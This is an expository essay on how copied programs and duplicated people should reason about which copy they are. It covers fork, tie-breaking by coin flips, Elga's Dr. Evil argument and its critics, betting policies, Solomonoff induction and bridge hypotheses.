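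Messages cause errors when two robots share the name JP-B4. A technician who radios "JP-B4 is leaking oil" will send both to the shop. Anderson and Perlis also imagine a rescue team whose robots share everything they perceive and believe. Each belief needs a tag naming the robot that holds it, because otherwise a robot in front of a train might stand still because a teammate is hiding from a tiger. Two copies of JP-B4 would put the same tag on their beliefs, so one could still act on the other's beliefs by mistake.

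How the action inventory model works depends on what an inventory is. If it is a list in memory, copying duplicates it, so both machines in the two-room case would list "machine 1 opens the left-hand door" as something they can do, and both would try to do it. If the inventory is what each machine can actually do, the inventories differ, but something has to compare the program's intention with the machine it is running on.

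The operator could put a filter in each room that passes on only commands with that room's number. Network cards do something similar when they ignore messages addressed to other cards. Both copies could then issue the command "Room 1: open the left-hand door", and only the door in Room 1 would open, even though neither copy knew where it was. The filters are like the chief executive's helpful assistants. They work because the operator gave each filter its own room number instead of copying it from the other.

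### How fork tells two processes apart

Computers routinely copy running programs. On Unix and similar operating systems, a running program, or process, can copy itself by calling the function *fork*. The new process, called the child, gets a copy of the memory of the original, called the parent. Both then continue from the point where *fork* returns.

The call returns a different number in each process. In the child, it returns 0. In the parent, it returns the child's process ID, a positive number that the system uses to keep track of the child. (If the copying fails, it returns −1, and there is no child.) A program can use the result like this:

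```
n = fork()
if n = 0: do the child's job
if n > 0: do the parent's job
```

Both processes contain all three lines, but they do different jobs because the system has given them different values of *n*. The program needs neither advance information about which process it will be nor a word for "I".

Every new child gets a 0 from fork, so the 0 means something like "you are the new one" rather than naming a particular child, and what it refers to depends on which process receives it. The parent gets a positive number that is more like the child's name, which it needs because it may have several children to keep track of. If the child later calls fork itself, it gets a positive number from that call, because it is now a parent.

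Saved values can still cause errors. Suppose a process gets its own ID from the system, stores it and then calls fork. Both processes now have the parent's ID in memory, which is wrong for the child. Price's register has the same problem. The child can correct the error by requesting its ID from the system again, which is the equivalent of stamping its feet.

The operator in the two-room case could do what fork does and write a 1 into one machine's memory and a 2 into the other's before restarting them. Each copy could then use its number to identify its room. A designer who controls the copying should probably do this, but it doesn't help if somebody else copies the program without adding the numbers.

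### Breaking a tie

Without something like fork's two return values, deterministic copies with the same inputs can never come apart. Let *s*ₜ and *s*′ₜ be the states of the two copies after *t* steps, and let *x*ₜ be the input that both receive at that point. The program is a function *f* that determines the next state:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *x*ₜ) and *s*′ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*′ₜ, *x*ₜ).

The copies start in the same state, so *s*₀ = *s*′₀. If *s*ₜ = *s*′ₜ at some step, then *f* receives the same state and the same input in both machines, so *s*ₜ₊₁ = *s*′ₜ₊₁. By induction, the states are the same at every step. Each output depends only on the state and input, so the outputs are the same too.

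Letting the copies exchange messages doesn't help if they do it in lockstep. Each sends and receives the same message at the same time as the other, so the proof still applies. If the program is "take the job unless the other copy has claimed it", both copies will claim it at the same time. A cleverer program won't do any better, because the proof holds for every *f*. Real machines usually avoid this problem because their inputs differ slightly, as when one message arrives a moment before the other.

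Computer scientists call this problem electing a leader in an anonymous network, where processors have no names to tell them apart. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that deterministic programs can't solve it in certain symmetrical networks. Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh then showed how processors in a ring of known size can solve it with random choices.

For two copies, coin flips are enough. Each copy flips a fair coin and tells the other the result. If one has heads and the other has tails, the copy with heads takes the job. If the results are the same, they flip again. Two of the four equally likely outcomes separate the copies, so each round succeeds with a probability of 1/2. Let *E* be the average number of rounds. There is always at least one, and half the time the copies are back where they started, so

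*E* = 1 + ½*E*, which gives *E* = 2.

The chance that they are still tied after ten rounds is 1/1,024. No fixed number of rounds is guaranteed to break the tie, but the chance of failure soon becomes negligible.

The coins have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong. Many programs produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number in memory, called a seed. Copying the program copies the seed, so both copies get the same sequence of heads and tails and stay tied forever. The formula is part of *f*, so the proof covers it. To break the tie, the copies need separate sources of physical noise or different seeds supplied from outside.

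Coin flips can also let Teller's two red robots work out which square each is on. In each round, each robot stamps only if its coin lands heads. When exactly one robot stamps, the report lists a single square. The robot that stamped can conclude that it is on that square, and the other that it is on the remaining one. This also takes two rounds on average.

The copies in the two-room case can't learn their location this way, because they have no mirrors. They can use coin flips to decide which of them will do a job, but the copy that gets heads still doesn't know whether it is in Room 1 or Room 2.

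## Whether there is a correct probability of being a given copy

A copy that can't learn which of two rooms it is in may still have to bet on it, so it needs a credence for each room. The usual credence for two exact copies is 1/2. Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* gives the best-known argument that any other credence would be a mistake.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a moon battlestation that nobody can break into. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never sends false or misleading messages. The Force tells him that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put the duplicate in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he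 doesn't.

Someone who stayed certain of being Dr. Evil would ignore the threat. Elga argues that the reader of the message should be exactly as confident of being Dup as of being Dr. Evil, and should therefore surrender.

He defends the general principle that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. Two centred worlds are *similar* if they belong to the same possible world and their marked individuals are in subjectively indistinguishable states. For programs, identical memory and input can stand in for indistinguishable experience. The principle applies once someone believes that the duplicates really exist. It doesn't require people to take every sceptical story seriously, because a brain in a vat that exists only in some other possible world isn't similar in this sense.

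Dr. Evil can't use his memory of growing up as Dr. Evil to rule out being Dup, because he knows that Dup has the same memories. Elga compares him to O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car and knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00, forget having woken, and wake again at 2:00. When O'Leary wakes and remembers no earlier waking, he can't conclude that it is 1:00, because he wouldn't remember one at 2:00 either.

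### From a coin toss to one half

So far this shows only that Dr. Evil should be unsure. To get the figure of 1/2, Elga turns to a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and in the morning both people wake in indistinguishable states. During the night the researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and no effect on the duplication. Al knows the whole plan in advance. The argument makes three claims about his credences on waking:

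1. His credence in heads should be 10%, the coin's known chance.
2. On the supposition that he is Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%, because the toss has no bearing on who he is.
3. On the supposition that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should again be 10%.

HA is Al's credence that the coin landed heads and he is Al, TD is his credence that it landed tails and he is the duplicate, and TA and HD are defined in the same way. Premise 2 says that HA/(HA + TA) = 0.1, so TA = 9HA. Premise 3 says that HA/(HA + TD) = 0.1, so TD = 9HA as well. TA and TD are equal and, by premise 1, add up to 0.9, so each is 0.45. HA is then 0.05, and HD must also be 0.05 to bring heads up to 0.1. Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5. The coin had nothing to do with the duplication, so his credence should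 be the same without the coin.

Premise 3 is the controversial one, and Elga supports it with a case called Coma. If the coin lands heads, the researchers let Al wake and put the duplicate into a coma. If it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, which is the supposition in premise 3. Elga thinks this person has learned nothing about the toss and should keep a 10% credence in heads. If Al could trust his memories of being Al, he would wake up sure of heads. He could work out the night before that whoever woke would be right to be sure of heads, although the chance of heads was only 10%.

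Readers who doubt that Coma matches premise 3 can consider an intermediate case in which both people wake, and five minutes later the researchers use the coin to decide who stays awake. Anyone still awake after that has learned what premise 3 supposes. If the delay is reduced to zero, the case becomes Coma.

### Objections to the proof

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that this reasoning is circular. Al has lost some information, because he no longer knows who he is, and he has gained the information that his identity is tied to the toss. Let *p* be his credence that he is Al in the case where both people wake. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in heads in Coma is then

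0.1*p* / (0.1*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*)).

This is 10% if *p* is 0.5, 50% if *p* is 0.9, and about 92% if *p* is 0.99. Keeping the credence at 10% therefore means assuming that *p* is 0.5. Azhar and colleagues still consider equal credences reasonable when there is no reason to favour either person, but they don't think Elga has derived them.

However, one reason for the 10% doesn't assume indifference. Only one person wakes in Coma, so an outside observer can ask whether that person is Al. Both the observer and the person who wakes know that if the researchers ran the experiment 100 times, the person who woke would be Al about 10 times.

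Adlam accepts that the coin fixes the right credence in Coma but rejects the step back to the case where both people wake. People usually treat their credence in heads *on the supposition* that something is true as the credence they should have if they *learned* it. Adlam says this is an interpretation of conditional probability, which is defined as a ratio of credences. If nothing fixes Al's credence that he is Al, nothing fixes that ratio either, so it need not equal 10%.

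In the version with the five-minute delay, this reply leads to a betting loss. Suppose Al and the duplicate both wake with a credence of 0.9 in being Al. Each would pay up to 5 points for a ticket that returns 10 if the coin landed heads, with a refund for whoever goes into the coma. Five minutes later, the one still awake has a credence of 0.1 in heads and would sell the ticket for 1 point. Having paid 5, that person loses 4 points however the coin landed. Starting with a credence of 0.5 in being Al avoids the loss, since the ticket is worth 1 point at both times. So Adlam needs to explain why someone with a different credence isn't making a mistake.

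Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, thinks there may be no single probability that Al should assign to being a given copy. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each slot the same probability. Nobody has comparable grounds for a precise probability of a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson calls the first case risk and the second uncertainty, and he thinks not knowing which duplicate one is is a case of uncertainty.

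On this view, Al can no longer treat the coin in Coma as an ordinary gamble once he wakes. Weatherson compares this to a case in which Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. When she hears Mack celebrating next door, she learns that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Her credence that the die landed on 2, which was exactly 1/6, becomes as vague as her credence that horse 2 won.

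Weatherson represents such vagueness with a range of probabilities. Al might assign the range 0.2 to 0.8 to being Al and the same range to being the duplicate, which treats the two alike without settling on 1/2. This represents ignorance accurately, but it gives a program less guidance than a single probability would. For the ticket that costs 4 points and pays 10 in Room 1, the expected value would range from −2 to +4, so the program would need another rule to decide whether to buy.

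Indifference can also give conflicting probabilities when there are infinitely many duplicates. Weatherson imagines that Dr. Evil has made an endless series of immortal copies of a woman called Morgan and erases their memories every fifty years. Each has a serial number on her left leg and the number of past erasures on her right, both in invisible ink. Morgan wonders whether her left number is at least as large as her right. If the left number is 57, only 58 of the infinitely many possible right numbers make this true, so indifference gives it a probability of 0. If the right number is 68, only 68 of the possible left numbers make it false, so indifference gives it a probability of 1. The same reasoning applies whatever the left or right number is. Weatherson counts this against indifference but doesn't claim to refute it, since some theories of probability allow such results. The problem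 doesn't arise for an operator with a finite number of machines.

Elga is also uneasy that Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his battlestation with brains in vats that match his own state and face torture if they *surrender*. With 99 of them, he would have a credence of 99/101 in being one of the brains, and would refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains on its side, and Dr. Evil with millions, and it would be strange for the fate of the Earth to depend on who could build the most.

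### Credences that record a goal

Adlam's objection to the proof relies on the distinction between pure and superficially self-locating credences. Ordinary probabilities can supply a superficial credence, such as one about what time one woke up. They can also supply the credence of a driver who treats themselves as a random draw from all the drivers on a motorway, because a series of events put them in their place in the traffic. In Dr. Evil's case, no process placed anyone in one body rather than the other, so there is no ordinary probability to supply the credence. Adlam suspects that indifference seems compelling because people formed their intuitions in everyday cases, nearly all of which are superficial.

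Real agents are usually unsure about the world as well. Suppose a copy assigns a credence of 0.8 to both machines having started and 0.2 to a power cut having stopped the one in Room 2. On Adlam's view, evidence about power cuts can constrain the 0.8, but nothing constrains how the copy divides that 0.8 between being in Room 1 and being in Room 2.

Adlam uses an example adapted from the philosopher David Albert to test whether betting could supply a constraint. Researchers make five copies of a sleeping woman, destroy the original and keep the copies in comas for a year. They assign the copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random and feed each in proportion to her number. On waking, each copy bets on her own number before she can find out how heavy she is. The copies are in the same state, so they all make the same bet.

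If they want the most winnings in total, they should bet on 1, because two of them will win. But they might care more about winnings that go to heavier copies. Suppose they weight each copy by her number. A bet on 1 then scores 2 out of 18 and a bet on 10 scores 10 out of 18, so they should bet on 10. More generally, suppose the goal is to maximise

*G* = *c*₁*W*₁ + *c*₂*W*₂ + … ,

where *W*ᵢ is what copy *i* wins and *c*ᵢ is how much her winnings count. The best strategy is the one that would maximise expected winnings for someone whose credence in being copy *i* was *c*ᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. Choosing the goal therefore fixes the credences, and no experiment could correct them. An ordinary bet is different, because a gambler who has decided to win as much money as possible still has to find out whether the coin is biased.

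Adlam concludes that an agent's credences about which copy it is record how much it cares about each copy, and that rationality doesn't dictate what to care about. Adlam's *Questioning Self-Location* gives the example of seven duplicates whose hair is dyed different colours. If the red-haired one is about to die and can't enjoy her winnings, the duplicates might reasonably bet as though none of them had red hair.

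The same idea gives Adlam an answer to the five-minute delay. A person who cares nine times as much about Al's points as about the duplicate's can keep valuing the ticket at 5 points after the five minutes, and so avoid the loss, because heads has only a 10% chance but would make Al the winner. An observer can distinguish that 10% chance from the extra concern for Al in Coma, but when both people stay awake there is no such probability to distinguish from the concern.

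I find this less convincing as a description of a purely selfish person. Dr. Evil cares only about himself and wants to know whether he is in danger, not how to divide his concern between two people. Adlam can reply that betting results still couldn't justify his credence, because each reader of the message is either Dr. Evil or Dup, and those facts could favour only a credence of 1 or 0. That is a good reason to doubt that practical success supports 1/2, but it doesn't show that his credence was a measure of concern.

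### Two ways to divide the possibilities

Even if practical aims don't require equal credences, the evidence may. The usual rule is to divide one's credence equally among possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. But one can often list the possibilities in more than one way, a problem philosophers call Bertrand's paradox. In Adlam's example of a die, someone who lists the six faces gives a "one" a probability of 1/6, while someone who lists "one" and "not one" gives it 1/2.

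Nobody would take the second list seriously for a fair die, because the way people throw it favors no face, and a long series of throws would confirm this. But a weighted die would need different probabilities, so even the natural list depends on facts about the world. Adlam argues that copying offers no such facts, because no process selects which copy one is, and so there are no symmetries or results to check the probabilities against.

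The paradox can arise with only two machines. Suppose the computer in Room 1 has two processors that run every step of the program in parallel to catch faults, while the one in Room 2 has a single processor. Counting computers gives a credence of 1/2 to being in Room 1, but counting processors gives 2/3. An observer could know every detail of the hardware and still not know whether to count computers or processors.

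Quantum branches raise a similar problem. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* describes an experiment in which Alice's device measures a particle that is equally likely to be "up" or "down", and Bob's device measures another particle only if hers is "up". This produces at least three branches. If Alice hasn't looked at her result and counts three branches equally, she should give 2/3 to "up". The standard quantum rule gives 1/2, and Bob's measurement doesn't change it. The paper replaces counting with the principle that changes to the surroundings alone shouldn't affect an observer's probabilities for a local result. It derives the quantum rule for branches from this principle, and equal credences for ordinary copies from a stronger version. Adlam replies that a symmetry in how the branches arise is not a symmetry in any process that puts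 an observer in one of them.

The philosopher David Builes has defended indifference against this kind of objection. His version specifies the list, with one entry for each similar centred world, and he argues that nothing could favour one entry over another, since "I am in Room 1" is no simpler or more explanatory than "I am in Room 2". Adlam compares specifying the list to adopting a rule that every face of every die is equally likely, which is definite but wrong about weighted dice. She replies to his second point that reasons wouldn't favour any entry on a finer list either. She also doubts that dice and copies call for the same response, because the reasons about a die exist and happen to balance, while there could be no reasons of that sort about copies.

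Builes also points out that someone who is more confident of being in Room 1 must accept that their duplicate in Room 2 is just as confident of being in Room 1. That seems awkward, but Adlam says it is irrational only if there was a correct credence that one of them failed to hold. Two copies with credences of 1/2 are also in identical states, and neither is certain of the truth.

Another defence starts with the case where none of the observers in a person's exact state is a simulation. The person can then surely be certain of not being one. If one in a thousand is a simulation, it seems that they should be almost certain. Adlam answers that the certainty in the first case may come from a different belief, that experiences like theirs are incompatible with being a simulation. A single simulated duplicate makes that belief false, however many other duplicates there are, so the credence need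 not fall gradually from 1 as the proportion of simulations rises. This blocks the argument, though it is hard to believe that a person who knows that only one of the thousand is a simulation has no more reason to bet one way than the other.

### Kirk's fifty-cent bet

The physicist Vaidman (2025), in *Probability of self-location in the framework of the many-worlds interpretation*, blames such disputes on abstract ideas about the self. He defines a self by what physical interactions could detect. A self occupies one place at one time and differs macroscopically from every other self, if only in location. On this definition, two machines in the same state in different rooms are two selves. The same is true of two Captain Kirks whom a faulty transporter has put on a planet with their eyes closed, one on the left in green and the other on the right in blue.

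Vaidman defines a Kirk's probability of wearing blue as the fraction of a dollar he would pay for a game that returns a dollar if he is wearing blue. But an outsider who can see the outfits would offer the game only to the Kirk in green, so each Kirk should refuse. To avoid this, Vaidman lets each Kirk choose which colour to bet on and keep his choice secret. Each is then willing to pay fifty cents.

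The bet defines "probability" in terms of behaviour, but it doesn't show that the price should be fifty cents. Suppose both Kirks have a credence of 0.7 in blue and each pays 70 cents to bet on it. One gains 30 cents and the other loses 70. Their combined loss of 40 cents looks like a mistake to someone who counts both Kirks equally, but not to someone who cares much more about the Kirk in blue.

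The Kirks could also guess their colours by tossing separate coins. Each would then have a 1/2 chance of being right, and an observer could confirm this by repeating the game. But this probability comes from the coins. If two Kirks wore green and one wore blue, each would still be right half the time, while indifference would give each a credence of 1/3 in wearing blue.

So the definition assumes a weighting. For the quantum case, Vaidman adds one as an explicit postulate on top of the laws governing the quantum state. Under this postulate, an agent who doesn't know which branch they are in has to bet according to each branch's "measure of existence". He allows indifference between branches only when their amplitudes are equal, because a difference in amplitude would be a reason to favour one. He also grants that people may bet differently because they care more about some of their successors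 than others.

### The copies that guess "A"

Repeating an experiment is the usual way to check a probability. The LessWrong post *No, you don't need self-locating evidence* applies this to a person who may be in Paris or California and may have a clone in the other place. It argues that "I" am in Paris in half of the repetitions, so the probability is 1/2 whether or not there is a clone. This works if a random process sends a particular person to one city or the other. But if every repetition simply puts one copy in each city, the set-up doesn't imply that anyone is in Paris half the time. Adlam makes the general point that uncertainty isn't purely self-locating if one can follow the same individual from trial to trial.

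Wei Dai, who proposed the torture button, devised an experiment in a LessWrong discussion that shows how much depends on whom one follows. It begins with a subject labelled A0, and each round goes as follows:

1. The experimenter makes two copies of A0, labelled B0 and C0.
2. Without seeing their labels, all three guess "A" or "not A".
3. The experimenter tells them their labels, then copies each of them once more to make A1, B1 and C1.
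4. A1 gets a cake if A0 guessed correctly, B1 gets one if B0 did, and C1 gets one if C0 did.
5. The experimenter deletes everyone except A0, who goes on to the next round.

The extra copies are there so that A0 doesn't get sick of cake. The three guessers are in the same state, so they give the same answer unless they choose at random. One cake is eaten per round if they say "A", and two if they say "not A".

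After ten rounds, A0 remembers hearing "A" all ten times, and all three guessers start the next round with that memory. A program that set its credence by the frequency in its memory would say "A" every time, and its copies would get half as many cakes as they could have had.

Another participant objected that deleting observers to change the frequency was cheating. If someone tosses a coin repeatedly and kills the subject the first time it lands heads, any survivor remembers only tails, but the subject was still right to expect heads half the time. The objection is fair for coins, because the killings don't change the coin's chance of landing heads. In Dai's experiment, no chance process assigns the labels, so there may be no correct probability that A0's memories could misrepresent.

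Including the deleted copies doesn't settle the matter either, because there are several ways to include them. The table leaves out the cake-eaters:

| What one counts | Share of "A" after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A0's memory | 100% | 100% |
| The average of the shares that A0 and every deleted B0 and C0 remember | about 72% | about 95% |
| Every occasion on which a guesser hears a label | 33% | 33% |

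The average rises towards 100% because a copy deleted in a late round remembers hearing "A" in every earlier round. An observer can predict every figure in the table. Choosing the last row supports both a credence of 1/3 in being A and the guess that produces the most cake. But someone who wanted the survivor to have as many correct guesses as possible would guess "A".

The problem arises even without deletion. Suppose an operator splits a program into two copies, labels them 1 and 2, and does the same to every copy for ten rounds in total, deleting none. Of the resulting 1,024 copies, 672 have seen the label 1 between four and six times, and one has seen it every time. It is accurate to predict that most copies will see each label about half the time. But concluding "I should expect to see each label about half the time" requires giving every copy's history the same weight, which is the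 indifference principle again.

### What a credence of one half predicts

Suppose a program in the two-room case reports a credence of 0.5 that it is in Room 1. If it doesn't use the number to choose anything, an observer can use the report to predict only what appears on the screen. If it does use the number, and maximises its own expected points, it will buy a ticket worth 10 points in Room 1 for less than 5 points and refuse it for more. It will do the same for a ticket on Room 2. Both copies will behave this way, and an observer can predict which copy will win with each ticket.

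We can't tell from these purchases whether the program has a credence of 1/2 or a goal that counts both copies equally. If both copies buy the ticket at a price of *c*, their total gain is 10 − 2*c*, which is positive whenever *c* is below 5. A program that maximised this total would make the same purchases without any credence about its location. The two programs would behave differently only after a copy had read its number and could give up 3 points so that the other copy received 5. A program that maximised its own copy's points would refuse, and one that maximised the total would accept.

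An observer also can't tell from the report what the program will do if the operator starts a third copy in Room 3. The program might lower its credence in Room 1 to 1/3, or keep it at 1/2 and divide the rest between the other two rooms. The observer could find out by reading the code that produced the 0.5.

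## Learning from evidence when copies observe different things

A copy's credence about its location can affect what it believes about the rest of the world. Suppose an operator tosses a fair coin to choose between two procedures, copies a program onto 100 numbered machines, and shows each copy a red or a blue screen. Under procedure A, the copies on machines 1 to 99 see red and the copy on machine 100 sees blue. Under procedure B, only the copy on machine 1 sees red. A copy that sees red but doesn't know its machine's number has to judge which procedure the operator used.

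This case is probably the best argument for keeping self-locating credences. "Some copy sees red" is certain on both theories, so it favours neither. More detail doesn't help, because all the copies have the same memory and "a copy with this memory sees red" is also certain on both. "I see red" is different. By the rule of indifference it has a probability of 0.99 on A and 0.01 on B, so after starting at even odds the copy should favour A by

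(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.01) = 99 to 1.

Most people would agree that the copy has strong evidence for A, but it seems to have none if it can use only facts that an observer could state. The same problem could arise in physics. In a large enough universe, every possible instrument reading occurs for some observer whichever theory is true, so no reading would count against any theory.

### The same odds from a betting policy

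A policy can produce the same odds without giving any copy a credence about its number. Suppose each copy that sees red may buy a ticket that costs *c* points and pays 100 if A is true. The copies that see red all make the same choice. If they buy, 99 copies gain 100 − *c* if A is true, and one copy loses *c* if B is true. The expected total is

½ × 99 × (100 − *c*) − ½ × *c* = 4,950 − 50*c*,

which is positive when *c* is below 99. A program that maximises the total will therefore pay up to 99 points, like a copy with a credence of 0.99 in A that counts only its own points.

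*Anthropics without Reference Classes* similarly proposes that people should think of themselves as the collection of all their copies and rely on ordinary prior probabilities. A copy that sees red could then keep a credence of 1/2 in A and still pay up to 99 points for a ticket, because its decision buys 99 winning tickets if A is true and one losing ticket if B is true.

However, the 99 comes partly from the goal. The table gives the highest price worth paying for a ticket under each of four goals. Its last column compares two other theories with even priors. Every copy sees red under both theories, but there are 100 copies under "Many" and only one under "One". The ticket in that column pays 100 points if Many is true.

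| What the program counts | A against B | Many against One |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The total for all copies | 99 | about 99 |
| The average for all copies | 99 | 50 |
| One ticket shared by the whole group | 50 | 50 |
| Machine 1's points only | 50 | 50 |

The reply works for A and B if every copy has its own stake and the goal counts them all equally. It is less secure when the theories disagree about the number of copies, because maximising the total and maximising the average then lead to different bets. A program that maximises the total bets heavily on the theory with more copies before anyone has done an experiment. This resembles Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who uses self-locating credences to decide which theory of physics is right and tells physicists that they don't need to test it. However, the program's bets can be defended as reflecting the number of winners rather than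 the probability of the theory.

The reply is weakest for beliefs with nothing riding on them. A physicist may simply want to know whether A is true. One could turn accuracy into a stake by giving a copy that reports a credence *x* in A a penalty of (1 − *x*)² if A is true and *x*² if it is false. The expected total penalty for the copies that see red is

½ × 99 × (1 − *x*)² + ½ × *x*²,

which is smallest at *x* = 0.99. But averaging the penalty over the copies that see red, instead of adding it up, makes 0.5 the best report. Adlam extends her point about goals to accuracy: the best credences depend on whose beliefs we want to be true. Someone who thinks that red is evidence for A whatever anyone's goals are will not accept this as a substitute.

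### Evidence in large worlds

Adlam accepts much of what the objection treats as absurd. What Titelbaum calls the Relevance-Limiting Thesis holds that self-locating information should never change anyone's credences about what the world is like. Adlam thinks the thesis is false for superficially self-locating information, such as the time at which someone woke, because that is also an ordinary fact about a particular person. But she thinks pure self-locating information can't favour one world over another, because it only narrows down a position within a world.

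Adlam therefore recommends dividing credence among possible worlds first and then among the positions in each. In the case of the screens, both worlds contain a copy that sees red, so a copy that sees red still gives each theory a credence of 1/2. A copy that sees blue does the same. Adlam applies this reasoning to quantum branches and denies that seeing a result should favour a version of the many-worlds theory that gives more weight to that result. This is a serious drawback for supporters of the theory, who want ordinary measurements to count as evidence for it.

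Her argument depends on the claim that nothing rationally constrains pure self-locating credences. If the facts about A required a copy to assign credence 0.99 to being one of the machines with a red screen, and the facts about B required 0.01, seeing red would favour A. She considers an argument of this form and replies that neither laws nor symmetries can require such a credence. Anyone who accepts a principle of indifference can therefore reject her thesis.

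Bostrom and the physicists Mark Srednicki and James Hartle think that science in a vast universe needs self-locating credences, because every possible observation occurs somewhere in it. Adlam replies that scientists usually predict how likely a system in state X now is to be in state Y later, rather than merely that an observation will occur somewhere. A theory's dynamics gives that probability, however many such systems there are.

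A change to the screens shows how far this reply goes. Suppose each machine chooses its own colour at random, with a 0.99 chance of red on A and a 0.01 chance on B. Let *w*ᵢ be a copy's credence that it is on machine *i*. The probability of "I see red" on A is then

0.99*w*₁ + 0.99*w*₂ + … + 0.99*w*₁₀₀ = 0.99,

because the credences add up to 1. On B it is 0.01. The copy gets odds of 99 to 1 whatever credences it has about its location, so nobody needs to defend indifference. Experiments that test a theory's chances are like this. In the original case, each theory fixes the colours machine by machine, and the odds are (1 − *w*₁₀₀) to *w*₁. They are 99 to 1 if the credences are equal, but only even if the copy is certain that it is on machine 1.

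Adlam's reply therefore works for most laboratory evidence, but not for Srednicki and Hartle's own example, a colour that may differ between regions of the universe. She grants that this example needs self-locating credences but, in her view, scientists don't test real theories with evidence of that kind.

Another worry is that an observer in a vast universe might be a Boltzmann brain, in which case the system it seems to be measuring may not exist. Adlam suggests that scientists can start by assuming they aren't Boltzmann brains, since a Boltzmann brain couldn't do science anyway. The assumption gains some support if the resulting picture of the world agrees with it.

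### Learners with one input stream

Machine learning theory has precise definitions of ideal learners that don't mention experience. The best known is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. As *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes it, the learner receives one bit at a time from an environment, which could be any computer program, and tries to predict the next bit.

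1. It gives each program a weight of 2^−*ℓ*, where *ℓ* is the program's length in bits, so short programs count for more.
2. When a bit arrives, it discards every program that would have output something else.
3. It predicts a 1 with a probability equal to the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs whose next output is 1.

If only two programs were left, a 10-bit program that predicts a 1 and a 12-bit program that predicts a 0, their weights would be in the ratio 4 to 1, and the learner would assign a probability of 0.8 to a 1. No computer can carry out the full procedure, but Solomonoff proved that its predictions converge to the true probabilities in any computable environment. Marcus Hutter's AIXI adds actions and rewards. It calculates the expected reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed horizon and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest.

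Both learners predict "the next input", and copying makes that phrase ambiguous. Suppose an operator copies a Solomonoff learner into Rooms 1 and 2, where the next bits are 0 and 1. Both copies make the same prediction. A program that simulates the whole two-room world must output a single stream of bits, so it needs an extra instruction specifying which room's inputs to print. If the programs for the two rooms are equally long, they have equal weight. If the instruction for Room 2 is three bits longer, the Room 1 program gets 8/9 of their combined weight. The learner thus acts on a self-locating credence that nobody designed into it, and the lengths of these instructions determine that credence.

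Solomonoff's theorem applies to each copy's stream separately, and each copy soon learns to predict its own. The ambiguity remains because the theorem doesn't determine a correct prediction for the moment when one record has two continuations.

Soares identifies a more general problem, which is that these learners are outside the worlds they model. For example, a learner that considers only programs that run for at most *t* steps between bits needs more than *t* steps to check them all. Any program that models a world containing the learner must therefore also exceed the limit, so the learner assigns zero probability to its own existence.

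Soares also describes a game in which a box holds ten prizes. An agent can easily take one, or it can take all ten by solving a very hard computational problem. If the agent's hardware gets too hot, the box destroys the prizes. The reward depends on how the agent computes its action, whereas AIXI's environments respond only to the action. Soares leaves open how to locate an agent inside a world that computes it and how to define what the agent could have done.

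### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger calls learners that assume a strict boundary between themselves and the world "Cartesian", and gives Solomonoff induction as the standard example. The search for a replacement is called naturalized induction. The forum page *Naturalized induction* includes indexical uncertainty and self-replication among the problems that such a replacement must solve.

One repair is to separate a hypothesis into two parts. The first describes the physical world without singling anyone out. The second, a *bridge hypothesis*, connects that description to the learner's inputs, for example "my next bit is 1 if the sensor on machine 1 has a high voltage". After copying, the learner can be certain of the physical description but undecided between two bridge hypotheses. This makes the self-locating belief explicit and easy to inspect, but doesn't determine how much credence each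 bridge hypothesis should get.

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, lists several drawbacks of bridges. A bridge has to translate something like a quantum state into a camera's pixel values, and the agent's actions back into physical signals. Kosoy and Appel expect a bridge's description to be longer than that of the laws of physics. They argue that this extra length can harm practical learners much more than a Solomonoff learner, for which a thousand extra bits lead to at most about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes. For example, the time an agent needs to guess a password by trial and error grows exponentially with the password's length.

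Bridges also make some strange hypotheses short to describe. "The camera goes black" is complicated to describe in terms of particles but very simple in terms of inputs. The hypothesis "physics works normally until the camera goes black, and then everything changes" therefore takes only a few extra bits, so a learner will take it seriously even though, as Kosoy and Appel put it, throwing a towel over the camera shouldn't break physics.

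Finally, an agent in another universe could exploit the preference for short bridges by simulating the learner's surroundings on hardware with a very simple bridge. The learner may become confident that it is in the simulation, which would let the simulator influence its actions by choosing what to show it next. According to *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, such a simulator can reason from the fact that someone is feeding the data to a Solomonoff learner, while the learner can't use that fact itself.

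### Weighting locations by description length

One can use the address to set the credence instead of treating it as a nuisance. In *UD + ASSA*, the programmer Hal Finney (2005) combined two ideas into an approach now usually written UDASSA. The *universal distribution* assigns each string of bits the probability that a universal computer running a random program would output it, as his *Summary of UDASSA* explains. Under the *absolute self-selection assumption*, observers should reason as though their present state were a random draw from this distribution.

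Roughly, if it takes *k* bits to describe a world and *a* bits to locate an observer in it, that location adds 2^−(*k* + *a*) to the weight of the observer's state. Suppose A and B take equally many bits to describe, and each of the 100 machines has a 7-bit address. A copy that sees red then gives A 99 times as much weight as B, which agrees with indifference.

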